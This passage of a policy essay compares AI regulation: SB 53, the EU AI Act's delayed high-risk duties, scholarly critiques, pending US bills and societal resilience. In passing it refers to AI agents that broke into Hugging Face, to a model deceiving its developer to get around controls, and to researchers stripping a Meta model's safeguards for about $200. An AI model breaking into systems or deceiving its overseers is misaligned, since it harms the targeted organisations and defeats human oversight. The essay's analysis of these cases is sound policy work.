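California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

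Yet the act might not have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July agents met these conditions. California could fix this by widening the definition of a critical safety incident, without creating a new regulator.

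Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties mainly concern models offered on the EU market, so they are a less certain safeguard against an accident with an unreleased model in a Californian laboratory.

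The law professor Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), warns that rules of this kind bring costs of their own, which she calls "policy baggage":

- They usually assume that people will use the technology once somebody has fixed it, so officials may never ask whether to use it at all.
- They work best for harms that people can measure. A tester can count wrong doses of medicine, but can't easily put a number on lost dignity.
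- They can disguise political choices as technical ones. American regulators once used a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies into safe levels for humans, and that number was partly a policy decision.
- They often give injured people no compensation.

Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information about what is going wrong. Approval can prevent lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device barred a patient's claims under state law. If Congress created a system for approving AI models and said nothing about lawsuits, a developer could try the same defence.

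Most of these drawbacks depend on how legislators write the law. They can ban a use outright, as the EU did with nudification apps, and they can state that approval doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Harm is also hard to measure under liability. Shavell points out that courts are likely to make mistakes when they value something irreplaceable, such as a family photo album. Kaminski's argument is therefore a good reason to keep liability alongside regulation but a weak reason to rely on liability alone, especially when the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate.

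### What the EU's delay cost

The AI Act also sets much broader duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and arrange human oversight. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026.

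In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

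Companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money early, while competitors that had waited gained 16 months, so more companies may wait next time. During the delay, job applicants go without the extra protection, although discrimination and data protection law still applies to them. The same amendment created the nudification ban, which took effect about four months after the amendment did. The high-risk duties will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application.

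The comparison is a little unfair, because forbidding one kind of app is much easier than describing a safe hiring system. Despite the delay, the duties may be good rules that were passed before the standards needed to apply them were ready. But a legislature that writes broad duties early should probably tie their start date to the publication of those standards, so that companies don't prepare for a date that later moves.

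The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026) that the EU's broad approach and the opposite American one both fail by their own standards. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, which the Senate later removed by a vote of 99 to 1. Herbosch prefers a few narrow duties built on existing law, such as keeping good records and making clear who is accountable.

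The tenant whom a screening program rejected because of somebody else's debts could use records to prove her case. Records would do less to prevent a harm too large for the company ever to pay for. Herbosch tests his argument on liability and discrimination law, where a victim can usually complain afterwards, so his approach may suit those fields better than it suits the most dangerous models.

### Regulating the technology itself

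*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, argues that governments should oversee AI as a technology, from research onwards, as well as its particular uses. They give four main reasons. Many risks are inherent in the technology, so they exist wherever people use it. There are too many risks to pass a law about each. Users can apply a general-purpose system to purposes its developer never intended. And some harms will be unexpected, so a general review might catch harms missing from a list of specific risks.

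In one experiment, researchers took a language model from Meta and spent about $200 to remove its safeguards. The original model had refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but the altered one gave advice. That advice would not have been enough to cause a pandemic, since the recipe is not the hardest part. Still, the experiment is good evidence for the third reason, because a rule about how customers use the model would come too late once anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

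The first reason is weaker. For example, Guo and colleagues found that how often an agent leaks data depends partly on the software around the model. An inspector who approved the model alone would miss that part of the risk. The fourth reason is also overstated. A test can reveal an unexpected behaviour, but regulators can't test for a harm that nobody has imagined, and an approval might make buyers too confident.

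Because the future of AI is so uncertain, Arbel and colleagues recommend a "maximin" approach, in which regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. But strict rules could also lead to disaster if they delay a model that would have helped scientists stop an epidemic. Regulators then have to judge which disaster is more likely, so they still need the probabilities that the maximin approach was supposed to avoid.

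In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the law professor Noam Kolt focuses on rare events with very large effects. He argues that competition pushes developers to put performance before safety, and that if harm spreads across a whole society, most of it will fall on other people. He proposes that regulators try to anticipate such harms, use several strategies that are unlikely to fail at the same time, choose ones they can scale up quickly, keep experimenting, and give the worst outcomes more weight when they compare costs and benefits.

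It is hard to say how much more weight. If regulators counted the $10 billion disaster at three times its size, they could justify precautions costing up to $300 million instead of $100 million. But if they knew only that its probability was between 0.01% and 1%, the justified spending would range from $1 million to $100 million even without the extra weight. Uncertainty about the probability therefore matters far more than the weighting. Kolt accepts that nobody can reliably forecast the unknown. His advice to use several strategies is more useful, because an incident-reporting system, outside testing and a tested way to shut down a model would all help against more than one kind of disaster.

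### A regulator that can block models

The power to block a model is the strongest response short of a general ban on advanced AI. It suits harms that would be too large to compensate for or impossible to reverse. The European Commission already has a version of this power, since it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine the developer for refusing.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three major proposals pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

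Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. That would let the regulator adapt quickly, but developers might not know in advance what would lead it to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like any check at release, that approval would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion.

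The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the mix Shavell recommends. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see dangerous tests before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim would not have to show that an employee meant to break in. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

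Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

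David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The term describes a regulator that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Dickinson and Kaminski share the worry. Capture can happen even when everyone is sincere, because officials may depend on the companies for expertise, and a large company can absorb costs that would ruin a small one. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $100 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

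Some evidence supports Sacks. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill would have let evaluators work without a licence, required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates complained that the bill was too weak. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

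Amodei's November plan is harder to explain as a search for weak rules, because it would let the government stop his own company's training. It could still hurt smaller rivals more than his company. Congress could reduce that danger by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does, and by ensuring that companies don't choose or pay their own evaluators. Companies have interests whether they support or oppose regulation. Those interests are a good reason to read a proposed rule closely, but they don't show that the rule is bad.

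### Resilience

All of these rules are meant to change what AI companies or their customers do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience means that people and institutions can withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. For example, a hospital can keep offline copies of its records.

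Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. If they are right, institutions have some time to prepare. Resilience also helps when nobody can predict the next threat. Good backups help a hospital whether a criminal, a rogue agent or an ordinary bug deleted its files, so it doesn't need to know which of these risks is new.

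But the pace of change can vary. A hospital may take years to replace its computers, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only days. Some harms also can't be undone. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but a patient may die while they are missing.

Resilience also makes potential victims pay for backups and investigators to deal with risks that others create. Governments can shift some of those costs by law, as Britain did when it made banks reimburse scam victims. Fraud was an old risk and already a crime, but banks had no strong reason to prevent it until the new rule.
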